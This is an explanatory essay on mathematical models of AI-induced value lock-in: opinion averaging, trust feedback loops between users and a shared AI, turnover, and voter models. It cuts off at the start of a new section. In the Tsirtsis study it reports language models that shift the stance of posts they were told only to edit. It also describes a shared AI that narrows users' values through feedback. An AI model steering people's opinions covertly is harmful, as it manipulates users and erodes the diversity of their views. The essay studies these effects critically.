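# Open and closed populations in models of AI-induced value lock-in

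## What lock-in, turnover and open populations mean

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values or beliefs dominates a population and the population's own dynamics no longer dislodge it. AI researchers have proposed a new way this could happen. People ask an AI system what is right, the system learns from what people say, and each comes to confirm the other's views. Some mathematical models of this process predict that it ends in lock-in. Most of these models follow the same people from beginning to end, but in any real society people die and others take their places, and the newcomers must get their values from somewhere.

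Suppose the 1,000 people in a town all put their moral questions to the same AI. They often ask whether grown children have a duty to take in a frail parent. At the start, 600 of them think they do and 400 think they don't. The AI's developer has trained it on what the townspeople say, so it presents the duty as the usual view and gives the reasons for it more fully than the reasons against. A few doubters change their minds. At the end of the year, the developer trains a new version on the year's conversations, which now include fewer doubters, and the new version favors the duty slightly more. The town moves toward uniformity without the townspeople wanting it or the company choosing the answer.

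The example simplifies a loop that *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes for AI in general. People produce data, AI trained on the data affects how people behave, and their behaviour shapes the next round of data. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop and finds that the outcome depends on how far people and AI trust each other. The town has a shared AI, a single system that learns from everybody and answers everybody, whereas a personal AI models a single user. Real towns have both kinds, and some of their residents have relatives elsewhere whose views the town doesn't influence.

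### Stuck for good, stuck for ages, or just slow

Suppose that ten years later all 1,000 people affirm the duty. Whether the town has locked in depends on what can happen next, and modellers use "lock-in" for at least three different situations.

The town may have entered an absorbing state, which a model can enter but never leave. In that case, everyone holds the view, the AI has learned only from these people, and the model lets people change their minds only by listening to one another or to the AI. The probability that the opposite view returns is then exactly zero, however long the model runs.

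The probability is no longer zero if one rule changes. Suppose 20 people leave the town each year, 20 newcomers replace them, and each newcomer has a 1 per cent chance of reaching the dissenting view unaided. Suppose also that dissent spreads only if at least five of a year's newcomers share it, because a smaller group conforms. The chance of that in any one year is about 1.4 in a million, so the town would wait about 730,000 years on average for its first opening. If two dissenters were enough, the average wait would be about 59 years. Neither version is absorbing in the mathematical sense, but if five dissenters are needed, the town's residents would almost certainly not see an opening in their lifetimes.

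A slow response to change also differs from lock-in. Good public nursing homes might open, after which every newcomer rejects the duty while existing residents keep their opinions. If newcomers replace 20 randomly chosen residents out of 1,000 each year, 90 per cent of the town still affirms the duty after five years and about half does after 34. A survey team that visited twice in five years could easily conclude that opinion in the town was fixed, even though it was changing throughout and nothing was blocking it.

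Published definitions of lock-in differ. Qiu and colleagues first describe it as a "dominant and persistent position" for a set of ideas, which covers very long waits as well as absorbing states. Their formal model requires irreversible entrenchment, which strictly leaves only the absorbing state. The online post *what is lock in* collects several other definitions. One counts a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel's version starts from a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, an artificial general intelligence whose values never change. The town has no such ruler, so that definition does not apply to it. The probabilistic definition suits questions about turnover best, because a small change in a model's rules can turn "never" into "hardly ever" without making any difference within a human lifetime.

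### Closed and open populations

In a model, a closed population is one that nobody joins or leaves. In an open population, members leave and newcomers replace them. The turnover rate is the share of the population replaced per unit of time. In the town it is 2 per cent a year, which makes the average stay 50 years.

The control engineering paper *Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Hendrickx and Martin, 2017) distinguishes arrivals from departures, and calls a departure followed immediately by an arrival a replacement, which keeps the group's size constant. Each step of its model is either a replacement, with probability *p*, or a meeting, with probability 1 − *p*. In a meeting, two members picked at random both move to the average of their two opinions. On average, 1/*p* − 1 meetings separate one replacement from the next, or 19 when *p* is 0.05. Turnover in such a model is fast or slow only relative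 to how often people influence each other, so a rate of 2 per cent a year means little unless we also know how often people meet.

*On Lyapunov functions for open Hegselmann-Krause dynamics* (2023) uses the same vocabulary. It studies the well-known Hegselmann-Krause model, in which people listen only to those whose opinions are close to their own. According to the paper, earlier open versions of the model only replaced members and did not let the size of the group grow and shrink.

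Leaving turnover out is often a fair simplification. Hendrickx and Martin accept it where arrivals and departures are rare compared with the time the process takes. They doubt it for companies and whole societies, since in a large group somebody is always coming or going. For the spread of values, the share of people replaced probably matters more than whether anyone has left. The town replaces 2 per cent of its residents in a year, so a closed model of one year omits little. After 30 years, about 45 per cent of the original residents have gone. A prediction that a population will *never* leave a state must hold over any length of time, so leaving turnover out needs to be justified.

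Demographers use "open" and "closed" differently. The Population Reference Bureau's glossary defines a closed population as one with births and deaths but no migration in or out. Such a population has turnover, so it is open in the modellers' sense.

### Cohorts, and two kinds of generation

People who enter a population at about the same time form a cohort. In *Cohort Analysis* (1968), the demographer Norman Ryder defines a cohort more generally as a set of individuals who each went through some significant event during the same interval. The event is usually birth, but it can be marriage, a first job or, in the town, a first conversation with the AI. A society's average views can change without anyone changing their mind, because older birth cohorts die and younger ones with different views take their place. This is called cohort replacement.

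Ryder thought each new cohort poses a problem for a society's stability, because the society has to teach it the rules from the start. He also saw each cohort as an opportunity to change those rules. But he thought adults could revise their norms too, so a shift in average opinion may not come from turnover.

Ryder advised against using "generation" to mean "cohort", as historians and journalists often do. The word can mean a length of time, an era, the biological process of procreation or the relation of parent to child, and he wanted to keep only the last of these senses. It has since gained another sense in AI. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* presents Claude Fable 5 as the company's fifth "model generation", followed by versions 5.1 and 5.2. In work on feedback between people and AI, "after ten generations" could therefore mean ten rounds of training or ten steps from parent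 to child.

A human generation is much longer than an AI model's lifetime. *Estimating the human mutation rate from autozygous segments reveals population differences* cites an estimate of 26 to 30 years for a human generation. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists models' retirement dates alongside version names that include dates. Measured from the date in its name to its retirement, Claude Opus 4 lasted 13 months, Claude Opus 4.1 lasted 12, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14. Some older models lasted longer, such as Claude Haiku 3 at about 25 months. At 12 to 14 months each, between 22 and 30 model lifetimes would fit end to end in one human generation. This understates the pace of turnover because versions overlap. The date in Opus 4.1's name is less than three months after the one in Opus 4's.

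The town's turnover is 2 per cent a year, so less than 3 per cent of the residents change while a model version is in use for 14 months. The cycle of asking and retraining can therefore repeat many times among nearly the same people.

### How values reach a newcomer

A newcomer is a person who enters the population and has not yet acquired the value in question. Most newcomers are children. A migrant who has never considered the matter also counts, but one who arrives with a settled view does not.

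Newcomers get much of what they come to think through social learning, which means acquiring a value, belief or skill from someone or something that already has it. *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* (Tamariz, Walker and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard routes, which go back to the geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman. Transmission is vertical from parent to child, horizontal between peers, and oblique from an older person to a younger one who is not their child, such as from teacher to pupil. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman expected oblique transmission to produce uniformity and lasting tradition when a like-minded community presses on each young person. They expected that change could be quick when a single teacher or celebrity reaches many young people, because the next such figure may teach something else.

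In simulations, these routes become rules about who may copy whom. In *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution*, each simulated person picks a partner at random from a pool, such as their own age group or everyone older except their parents. The paper also includes an "age-neutral" rule that lets anyone copy anyone. It is worth checking whether a model uses this rule, because it removes any special influence older people have.

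The routes are much harder to tell apart outside a simulation, because two people who think alike may never have influenced each other. Tamariz and colleagues point out that people befriend those who already resemble them, and that parents give their children genes and a home environment as well as opinions.

AI adds a route of transmission from machine to person. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Culture*, argue that chatbots now serve as "cultural models", which people learn from much as they learn from one another. A shared AI does not fit neatly into either form of oblique transmission, because it takes in the views of many people, like a community, and delivers answers to many people, like a teacher. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's scheme links a community's influence with lasting tradition and a teacher's with rapid change, but has no rule for a system that combines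 them. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, argue that AI systems are better understood as a distinct cultural technology, with its own dynamics, than as humanlike minds. This is a reason not to model the AI as just another older neighbour. One difference is that the developer replaces the AI for everyone at once, while the town's residents leave one by one.

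Societies have changed their main route for passing on values before. Ryder describes how authority over upbringing passed from the family to the school when societies moved from relative stability into persistent change. This distanced children from their parents and tied them more closely to others their own age.

Newcomers can pass a value among themselves, but it must first come from AI, elders or independent exploration, because newcomers start with no view to teach. An elder is anyone already in the population from whom a newcomer can learn, including an older schoolmate. Independent exploration means forming a value or belief from one's own experience or inquiry rather than by copying a person or an AI, though what counts as inquiry is harder to define for values than for facts. A young woman in the town explores independently if she nurses her grandmother through a winter and draws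 her own conclusion about the duty to provide such care, but not if she asks the AI what people usually conclude. Most people learn from a mix of these sources, and models differ in the weight they give each one.

### What a replacement can bring in

The question for any open population is therefore whether replacing people brings in anything that was not already in the population or its AI.

When an old man in the town dies and a child grows up in his place, the child may learn about the duty from elders and take a view that one of them already held. If the child asks an AI that has trained only on the town, the view still comes from the town, but indirectly. An AI that has also trained on other towns' conversations, or on books from earlier centuries, may give the child a view that the town has lost, which is why the AI appears separately in the question. A child who explores may reach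 a view that neither the town nor the AI contained. Social learning in humans is also imperfect, as Brinkmann and colleagues note, and a child who miscopies an elder's view may end up with a new one without looking for it.

A model's assumptions about newcomers can determine in advance whether turnover brings in outside opinions. Hendrickx and Martin draw each arriving member's opinion at random from a fixed distribution, regardless of what existing members think. That is reasonable for a replacement sensor in a network, and perhaps for a migrant, but it guarantees that arrivals keep bringing in opinions from outside. If every newcomer instead copies a resident, arrivals never bring in outside opinions. Both populations are open, so knowing that a model is open is not enough to predict the effect of turnover.

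The effect of newcomers may also depend on whether the question at hand has a right answer. Tamariz and colleagues separate beliefs, which are claims about facts and about cause and effect, from attitudes, which are evaluative judgements. Qiu and colleagues make a similar distinction. Where objective truth is available, a population may converge on something false, such as the idea that the sun goes round the earth. Where it is not, the population may converge on something harmful, such as the acceptance of slavery. The distinction matters because newcomers can check beliefs against the world. People who measure the same thing independently, with no shared bias in their instruments, make errors that scatter around the true value, so new observers tend to pull a mistaken population towards that value, provided that they look for themselves and others listen.

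No one can measure what children owe their parents. Fresh experience might pull newcomers in several directions, or all of them towards whatever is convenient. Some philosophers think that moral questions also have right answers, but they have no agreed way to check them, and without one, fresh experience can't be relied on to lead newcomers to the right answer. In practice, moral and factual questions come mixed. The town could find out whether frail parents live longer at home, and a newcomer who learned the answer might think differently about what children owe them.

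## Why models with a fixed population converge for good

Researchers modelled how closed groups settle on an opinion long before anyone modelled chatbots. In the simplest of these early models, a group whose membership never changes reaches permanent agreement without any AI. The newer models of people and AI build on the same mathematics.

### Repeated averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot (1974) described the basic rule in *Reaching a Consensus*. Each person gives every member of the group, themselves included, a fixed weight, and each person's weights add up to one. In every round, a person's new opinion is the weighted average of everyone's current opinions. If *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*, and *x*ⱼ(*t*) is *j*'s opinion in round *t*, then

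*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*).

Suppose three residents of the town rate the duty to take in a frail parent from 0 to 100. Ana starts at 90, Bea at 60 and Carl at 10. In each round, Ana and Carl both give half their weight to their own rating and half to Bea's, while Bea gives half to her own and a quarter to each of theirs. After one round their ratings are 75, 55 and 35, after two they are 65, 55 and 45, and after three they are 60, 55 and 50. The gap between Ana and Carl halves every round, and all three converge on 55. Bea's starting opinion makes up half of the final rating because both of the others listen to her, while Ana's and Carl's make up a quarter each.

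An average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so the highest opinion in the group never rises and the lowest never falls. Whether the range shrinks to nothing depends on who listens to whom. Berger's condition, given in the survey *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020), is that the group reaches consensus if and only if, after some number of rounds, at least one person's starting opinion has some weight in everybody's current opinion. Two groups that ignore each other fail this condition. So do two people who each adopt the other's opinion completely, because they swap opinions forever. According to *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), the speed depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, which measures how much of the slowest-shrinking disagreement remains after each round. For Ana, Bea and Carl, it is one half.

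Once everyone holds 55, every average is 55, so the rule no longer changes anyone's opinion. The three approach that state but never quite reach it, though after ten rounds the gap is below 0.1. Because nothing new enters after the start, anyone who knows the weights and starting opinions can calculate the outcome in advance.

### Anchors that keep disagreement alive

Many real groups go on disagreeing for years. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990) explained this by adding stubbornness to the averaging rule. In their model, people never entirely let go of what they first thought. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, write the rule as

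*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *s*ᵢ *x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − *s*ᵢ) Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*),

where *s*ᵢ is the share of weight that person *i* keeps on their initial opinion. (They use a different letter.) If Ana, Bea and Carl each keep a fifth, they settle at about 67, 56 and 41. The gap between Ana and Carl closes from 80 points to 27 and then stops closing.

No single view dominates that group, so it isn't locked in, but its opinions are just as fixed. The equilibrium is unique and depends only on the weights and the initial opinions. Carl stays at 41 because he still remembers starting at 10 and the model never removes him.

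Tsirtsis and colleagues added an AI to this model. They had first asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts while preserving the meaning, but the language models tended to shift the opinions anyway. Gemma 3 12B, for example, pushed posts on feminism, abortion and climate change towards "in favor" and posts on atheism towards "against". In the mathematical version, an AI edits everything that people read from one another. If it moves each message a tenth of the way towards 100, a message written at 56 arrives at about 60. The AI does this in every round and the effects spread through the network, so Ana, Bea and Carl end up at about 79, 69 and 54, between 12 and 14 points higher than without it. But the AI's leaning is fixed and it learns nothing from its users, so the model has no loop in which people and AI confirm each other's views.

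### A loop of trust

Qiu and colleagues model that loop. Their agents estimate an unknown number, as the townspeople might estimate how many months longer frail parents live if they stay at home.

In each round, everyone makes one observation, which is right on average but noisy. A person's private belief is the average of their own observations so far. Its precision, the reciprocal of its variance, grows by the same amount each round, so we can count precision in observations. Someone who has made ten observations has a precision of ten.

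A person's aggregate belief combines their private belief with the beliefs that others report, each weighted in proportion to its precision. People can't see each other's private beliefs. They hear only aggregate beliefs, which already include what each person has picked up from others.

The trust matrix is a table of numbers that sets how much each agent trusts every other agent. A trust of 1 means accepting the other's reported precision at face value, 0.5 means treating it as half as much evidence, and 0 means ignoring it. Qiu and colleagues consider a group of *N* agents, made up of one AI and *N* − 1 people who talk only to the AI. The AI's trust in each person is λ₁, and each person's trust in the AI is λ₂.

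The problem is double counting. A resident tells the AI that the difference is about six months. The AI combines this with everyone else's reports and tells the resident its conclusion. The resident treats the conclusion as independent evidence, although it partly reflects their own opinion, and becomes more confident. They report this greater confidence to the AI, which treats it as new evidence. Qiu and colleagues think real systems resemble this, because developers treat users' preferences as if the AI had not influenced them, and users tend to see a chatbot as an objective third party.

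Whether double counting does lasting harm depends on whether confidence shrinks or grows each time it goes around the loop. Suppose the AI's belief has a precision of *q*. Each person adds λ₂*q* to their own precision. In the next round, the AI collects λ₁λ₂*q* from each of *N* − 1 people, so the original *q* comes back multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is below 1, the returning amount shrinks with each loop and eventually fades, but if it is above 1, confidence grows exponentially. A loop takes two rounds, so the average growth factor per round is the square root of (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

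With *N* = 101, the loop passes the threshold when λ₁ and λ₂ both exceed 0.1. Suppose both are 0.2, so that people and AI each treat the other's reports as a fifth as good as claimed. Confidence then quadruples with each trip around the loop. After 10 rounds, a resident who has made 10 observations is as confident as if they had made 1,019, although the whole group, including the AI, has made only 1,010. After 20 rounds, the resident is as confident as if they had made about 1.05 million observations, while the group has made 2,020. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.05, a resident's confidence levels off at about 1.4 times what their own observations justify, which is not excessive for someone who has also heard from 100 others.

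Exponential growth also gives the earliest evidence the most weight. Each new observation starts with a weight of one, while the loop has been multiplying the weights of older observations since they came in. When both trusts are 0.2, observations from the first two rounds eventually supply 75 per cent of a resident's belief, and those from the first four supply 94 per cent. In round 20, a resident's latest observation supplies about a millionth of their belief, so even good new evidence barely changes it.

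Qiu and colleagues prove a theorem for any trust matrix, but the published statement contains a slip. Its formula refers to the private belief, which converges to the truth whatever anyone else does, because it averages more and more independent observations. The proof in the appendix is about the error in the aggregate belief, and the result holds for that. For one AI and its users, the aggregate beliefs converge to the truth with probability 1 when (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1, and with probability 0 when it is above 1. In numerical runs, the beliefs approached the truth when this product was 0.9. They also did so at exactly 1.0, but with too much confidence. At 1.1, all 15 runs settled on something false.

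"False" here means "not exactly right", and the error may be small. In the example with trusts of 0.2, the residents' final estimate would typically miss the truth by less than a tenth of the usual error in one observation, because it draws on a hundred people's early evidence. (Strictly, their estimates end up alternating between two nearby values, because the people and the AI keep swapping beliefs.) But the residents can no longer improve that estimate. This matters most if the early evidence was biased or the truth later changes, and the model includes neither possibility.

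The threshold may also be harder to pass than it looks, because this AI adds up its users' confidence. An AI that averaged its 100 users would give each of them a trust of 0.01, and then (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ would exceed 1 only if people gave the AI's reports more weight than the AI's stated confidence in them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to shrink as groups grow, and that a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. They also show that lock-in survives when trust differs between people and drifts slowly, as long as the loop stays above the threshold. But in the model, trust never responds to experience. A resident whose own observations contradict the AI for years trusts it as much as before, whereas I expect many real people would start to doubt it.

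### A simulated population and a year of real conversations

Representing values as numbers makes the algebra tractable, but people hold values in words, so Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation with written opinions. It had 100 agents, each played by the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano, with short opinions on one of four topics from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In every round, the agents consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which based its view on theirs. Across eight runs, opinions on each topic started widely spread and ended tightly clustered near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

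The instructions probably contributed to this result. The researchers told the agents that they were keen to learn and that the authority had expertise. They also told the agents to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex, which discourages middle positions. All the agents were copies of one model and may have shared its leanings. They received no new evidence during the runs, though Qiu and colleagues suggest adding it. The simulation shows that such a loop can run in ordinary language, but it provides little evidence of how often real people would follow it.

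The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with early ChatGPT models over about a year. About 5.4 million concepts extracted from these conversations form a tree, with specific concepts as the leaves and broad clusters above them. The main measure of diversity takes two randomly chosen concepts and depends on the size of the smallest cluster that contains both. It runs from 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated. Most of the analysis covers the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

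Among these value-laden concepts, diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, and both changes were statistically significant. Across all concepts, diversity fell for both models. People may have shifted some kinds of task from one model to the other, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference on value-laden topics.

They found more consistent results around the dates when the site switched to a new model version. If each version learns from users whom the previous one influenced, diversity should start to fall faster after a switch. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test. On another measure, the trend turned upwards at one of the three switches, though not quite significantly. Other things can change at about the same time as a model version, and Qiu and colleagues say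 they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred.

WildChat's users are an open population. People joined and left the site throughout the year, so diversity could fall because different people arrived, even if nobody's interests narrowed. To address this, a further analysis compares each of the heaviest 1 per cent of users with themselves over time. Version changes were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed (*p* = 0.07). Among lighter users, diversity rose with use, perhaps because new users discover more things to do with a chatbot and those who find it repetitive leave. The data give some support to a feedback effect on what people talk about, but a year of conversations can't show whether it is permanent.

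### Personal AIs and a moving target

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal AI. It simulates 1,000 pairs of users and AIs, usually for 10,000 steps. A list of 60 numbers represents each user's values, and the AI keeps its own estimate of that list. A third list, the environment, represents the values that would serve people best under current social and technological conditions. This list changes over time, as when an ageing population alters what families need from one another.

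Four things change a user's values at each step: a little random exploration, a pull towards the average of their neighbours, a pull towards the AI's estimate, and a pull towards the environment as they learn from experience. The paper calls the strength of the AI's pull "alignment strength" (α), and the strength of learning from the environment is *w*_learn. The AI updates its estimate of the user at a rate λ, which is unrelated to the trusts λ₁ and λ₂ above. Because the estimate is a running average of the user's past values, an AI that faithfully reflects its user also slows changes in the user's values.

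When the environment moves in a constant direction, the users eventually follow it at the same speed and at a constant distance. That distance is

(α + λ) / (λ *w*_learn) × the speed of drift.

The default values are α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and *w*_learn = 0.05. The AI closes a tenth of the gap to its user in each step, so it keeps pace only when it trails the user by 10 steps' worth of drift. It then pulls the user back by a tenth of that distance, or one step's worth. To still move forward by one step's worth, the user needs a pull of two steps' worth from the environment. Learning closes only a twentieth of the gap to the environment in each step, so that gap must be 40 steps' worth of drift, compared with 20 without AI influence. The AI doubles the delay, but the users still change as fast as the world does.

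A sudden change has a similar effect. The table also shows how long users would take to close 90 per cent of the gap after a single jump in the environment, calculated from the same equations without drift or random exploration.

| Strength of AI influence (α) | Steady lag, in steps' worth of drift | Steps to close 90 per cent of a sudden gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 45 |
| 0.1 (default) | 40 | 97 |
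| 0.5 | 120 | 286 |

Tomašev and colleagues describe one strongly influenced population, with α = 0.5, as trapped after an extreme shock. But they stopped that run 120 steps after the shock. With the other settings at their default values, users would still have had about 37 per cent of the gap to close at that point, and they would have kept closing it. The paper's stability theorem implies that the effect of a shock dies away for any positive settings.

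Tomašev and colleagues' model produces this delay, rather than the permanent error in Qiu and colleagues' model, mainly because the outside world keeps its weight. Users close a twentieth of their distance from the environment in every step, however long they have held their values, so a larger gap produces a stronger pull. In Qiu and colleagues' trust model, confidence in old beliefs grows until new evidence hardly counts. Personal AIs are a less important difference, because the trust model's loop can also lock in a single user with a single AI if λ₁λ₂ exceeds 1.

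One extension of the personal-AI model shows how much the lag depends on that outside pull. In it, the AI filters what users learn about the world and replaces part of it with its own estimate of their values. Filtering half raises the default lag from 40 to 90 steps' worth of drift, and filtering nine tenths raises it to 490. The lag grows without limit as the filtered share approaches 100%. With complete filtering, the only influences left would be the users, their neighbours and their AIs, and the model would reduce to repeated averaging.

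In the other extension, institutions adapt to public opinion, so the environment follows what people think and the whole society changes more slowly. If institutions respond at a rate of 0.05 per step, norms move at half the speed of the outside pressure without AI influence, and at a third of the pressure's speed with the default AI. If the outside pressure is zero, the formula gives a speed of zero, which matters for moral questions because there may be no outside push in any particular direction. Tomašev and colleagues note that their model can't distinguish useful change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights, and that a strong anchor to older values might protect people when change is harmful.

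In their discussion of limitations, they also state that the simulations neither add nor remove agents, that this leaves out generational replacement, and that the model is therefore reasonable only within a generation. How much this restricts the results depends on how long a step lasts. 10,000 steps come to about 27 years, roughly one human generation, if a step is a day, and to about 192 years, longer than any human lifetime, if it is a week.

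### What closes each population

Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, state that all the classical models they cover, including DeGroot's and Friedkin and Johnsen's, assume an "idealistic closed community". The newer models keep that assumption. In each model, the same individuals stay throughout and carry something forward from the start. Replacement would remove what the person carries, though not necessarily what the AI carries.

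| Model | Who stays throughout | What they carry forward | What enters from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | The same people, with fixed weights | Current opinions, which are mixtures of the starting ones | Nothing |
| Friedkin and Johnsen | The same people, with fixed weights and stubbornness | Each person's initial opinion | Nothing |
| Tsirtsis and colleagues | The same people in a fixed network | Each person's initial opinion | An AI's constant leaning |
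| Qiu and colleagues, trust model | The same people and one AI | Every past observation and all accumulated confidence | New observations, whose weight shrinks towards zero above the threshold |
| Qiu and colleagues, simulation | The same 100 agents and one authority | Each agent's latest written opinion | Nothing |
| Tomašev and colleagues | The same 1,000 users, each with the same AI | Each user's values and the AI's record of them | A moving environment, whose pull keeps its strength |

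## Why replacing people is not enough when newcomers copy

Newcomers who copy residents bring in no outside opinions, and they can remove disagreement that a closed population would have kept. In the stubborn version of the averaging model, Ana, Bea and Carl settled at about 67, 56 and 41, because each kept a fifth of the weight on their starting opinion. Suppose Carl dies and Dan takes his place, with the same friends and stubbornness, but starts from Bea's current rating of 56. The three then settle at about 73, 65 and 62. The gap between highest and lowest falls from 27 points to 11, because Carl was the only one who had started at 10. Every later newcomer who copies a resident also starts inside the existing range, so the range of starting opinions can narrow but never widen.

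### Averaging with newcomers from outside

Engineers who study "open multi-agent systems", groups of interacting people or machines whose membership changes, seem to have found the opposite. Hendrickx and Martin prove that random replacement stops their averaging model from ever converging. Its expected disagreement, measured as the variance of opinions, settles at

σ² × 2*p*(*n* − 1) / (*p* + 2*n* − 1),

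where *n* is the size of the group, *p* is the probability that the next event is a replacement and not a meeting, and σ² is the variance of newcomers' opinions. For a large group this is close to *p*σ². When one event in 20 is a replacement, the group permanently keeps about 5 per cent of the variance that newcomers bring.

Continuing arrivals preserve much more disagreement than a single intake. In a growing group that Hendrickx and Martin consider, with an average of five meetings between arrivals, disagreement settles at a sixth of the newcomers' variance. If everyone had arrived first and then held the same number of meetings, less than 1 per cent would remain. To sustain disagreement, however, arrivals must keep pace with the group's size. If the same number of people join each year while the group grows without limit, disagreement eventually disappears.

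The formula predicts very little disagreement in the town. Suppose each of the 1,000 residents discusses the duty to parents with one other resident once a month. The town then has 6,000 meetings and 20 replacements a year, so *p* is about 0.3 per cent. If newcomers' ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, residents' ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A survey would find near-unanimity, but the town isn't locked in, because its average follows the newcomers' average. If newcomers start arriving with a different average, the town's average moves halfway to it in about 35 years.

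The argument against convergence depends on newcomers bringing opinions from outside the group, which almost certainly differ from those already present. If newcomers copy residents instead, they add no new disagreement while meetings continue to shrink what exists, so the group converges even though its membership keeps changing.

### Copying one resident

Some values are closer to a yes or a no than to a rating. Suppose residents leave the town one at a time, at random, and each newcomer who replaces them adopts the view of a randomly chosen resident. Population geneticists call this the Moran model. It is almost identical to the voter model, in which the same people stay and one of them at a time copies somebody else. Jochim and Bornholdt (2026), in *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics*, note that in a model, a person who changes their mind is indistinguishable from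 a person whose replacement holds the new view.

At the start, 60 per cent of the town affirm the duty. The number of affirmers rises by one if a doubter leaves and the newcomer copies an affirmer, with probability 0.4 × 0.6. It falls by one if an affirmer leaves and the newcomer copies a doubter, with probability 0.6 × 0.4. These probabilities are equal at every split, so the number drifts at random until one view dies out. Newcomers then have nobody to copy that view from, so unanimity is an absorbing state, just as in a closed population. The probability that a view wins equals its starting share, which is 60 per cent for affirmation.

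The wait can be very long. *Dynamics of Voter Models on Simple and Complex Networks* (2017) gives the average time to unanimity as

−*N* [*x* ln *x* + (1 − *x*) ln(1 − *x*)],

where *x* is the starting share of one view. One unit of time is *N* copying events, which here means one complete turnover. From an even split, the formula gives *N* ln 2, or about 0.69*N* complete turnovers. The town would need about 673 turnovers from its 60:40 start. At 50 years each, that is nearly 34,000 years.

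An office of 20 people who stay three years on average would need about 14 turnovers, or 42 years, to reach unanimity from an even split. Unequal influence also shortens the time. According to *Opinion Dynamics*, the time to unanimity grows less than proportionally with population size in networks where a few people have very many connections. But in a large population where everyone is equally likely to be copied, lock-in through copying alone would take too long to matter in practice.

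Turnover does not delay unanimity. If each resident also copies another resident once a year, the town would go from an even split to unanimity in about 693 years without turnover. With turnover, the 20 newcomers a year add 20 copying events to the residents' 1,000, so the town reaches unanimity about 14 years sooner.

### A few newcomers who choose for themselves

The absorbing state disappears if even a small share *e* of newcomers explore independently instead of copying. The simplest models represent this exploration as a coin toss between the two views. *Opinion Dynamics* traces this "noisy voter model" to Kirman (1993) and to Granovsky and Madras (1995).

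A town with explorers can always leave unanimity, but it may keep drifting back. *Herding and idiosyncratic choices* (Artime, Carro and colleagues, 2018) shows that the population spends most of its time near unanimity if *e* is below 2/(*N* + 2) and near an even split if *e* is above that. The threshold is about two explorers per complete turnover for any population size, or one every 25 years in the town. The table applies the paper's formula for the long-run distribution to the town.

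| Explorers per complete turnover (1,000 newcomers) | Share of time with at least 90 per cent on one side |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 81 per cent |
| 1 | 41 per cent |
| 2 | 20 per cent |
| 10 | 0.2 per cent |

With two explorers per turnover, every split from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, so the town spends about a fifth of its time in the lowest or highest tenth of that range.

Even in a country of ten million, two coin-tossers among ten million newcomers would be enough to meet the threshold. But the threshold describes an average over an unlimited future and does not show how soon a unanimous town would change. With ten explorers per turnover, the town has on average five dissenters after 50 years and about ten after 100. Dissent takes about 3,500 years to reach 25 per cent, half of its long-run average. If a fifth of all newcomers explored, reaching that level would still take about 170 years.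 By the probabilistic definition of lock-in, a town with ten explorers per turnover is locked in for many lifetimes, although it is far above the threshold.

The result holds in some variants of the model. *The noisy voter model on complex networks* (2016) finds that the threshold depends on who is connected to whom, but still shrinks towards zero as the population grows. *Consensus and diversity in multi-state noisy voter models* (2019) reports that with more than two values, no population size makes all outcomes equally likely, so it marks the transition with two population sizes instead of one.

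Changing the copying rule matters more. When people copy one random person, a view held by one resident in 1,000 is copied one time in 1,000. Artime and colleagues also study people who respond more than proportionally to larger groups, which gives a lone dissenter less than a proportional chance of winning anyone over. The threshold then no longer shrinks toward zero as the population grows, so a few explorers can't keep a country from becoming nearly unanimous.

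A rule that favours novelty has the opposite effect. In Jochim and Bornholdt's model, one of the *N* people switches to a brand-new opinion in each sweep of *N* attempted copyings, and nobody ever accepts an opinion they held before. Dominant opinions then rise and fall repeatedly, largely because people who leave the old majority can't return to it. Jochim and Bornholdt suggest that on long timescales the changes may mostly be replacements of one generation by another. If so, newcomers would also have to inherit the list of opinions their predecessors had rejected. Otherwise, a child who had never heard of an old view could take it up as new.

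### Asking an AI that reports the majority

Suppose now that residents keep their views for life, and that each newcomer asks the shared AI and accepts its answer, which is the majority view. The figures for the town below are calculated from this rule, not taken from published results.

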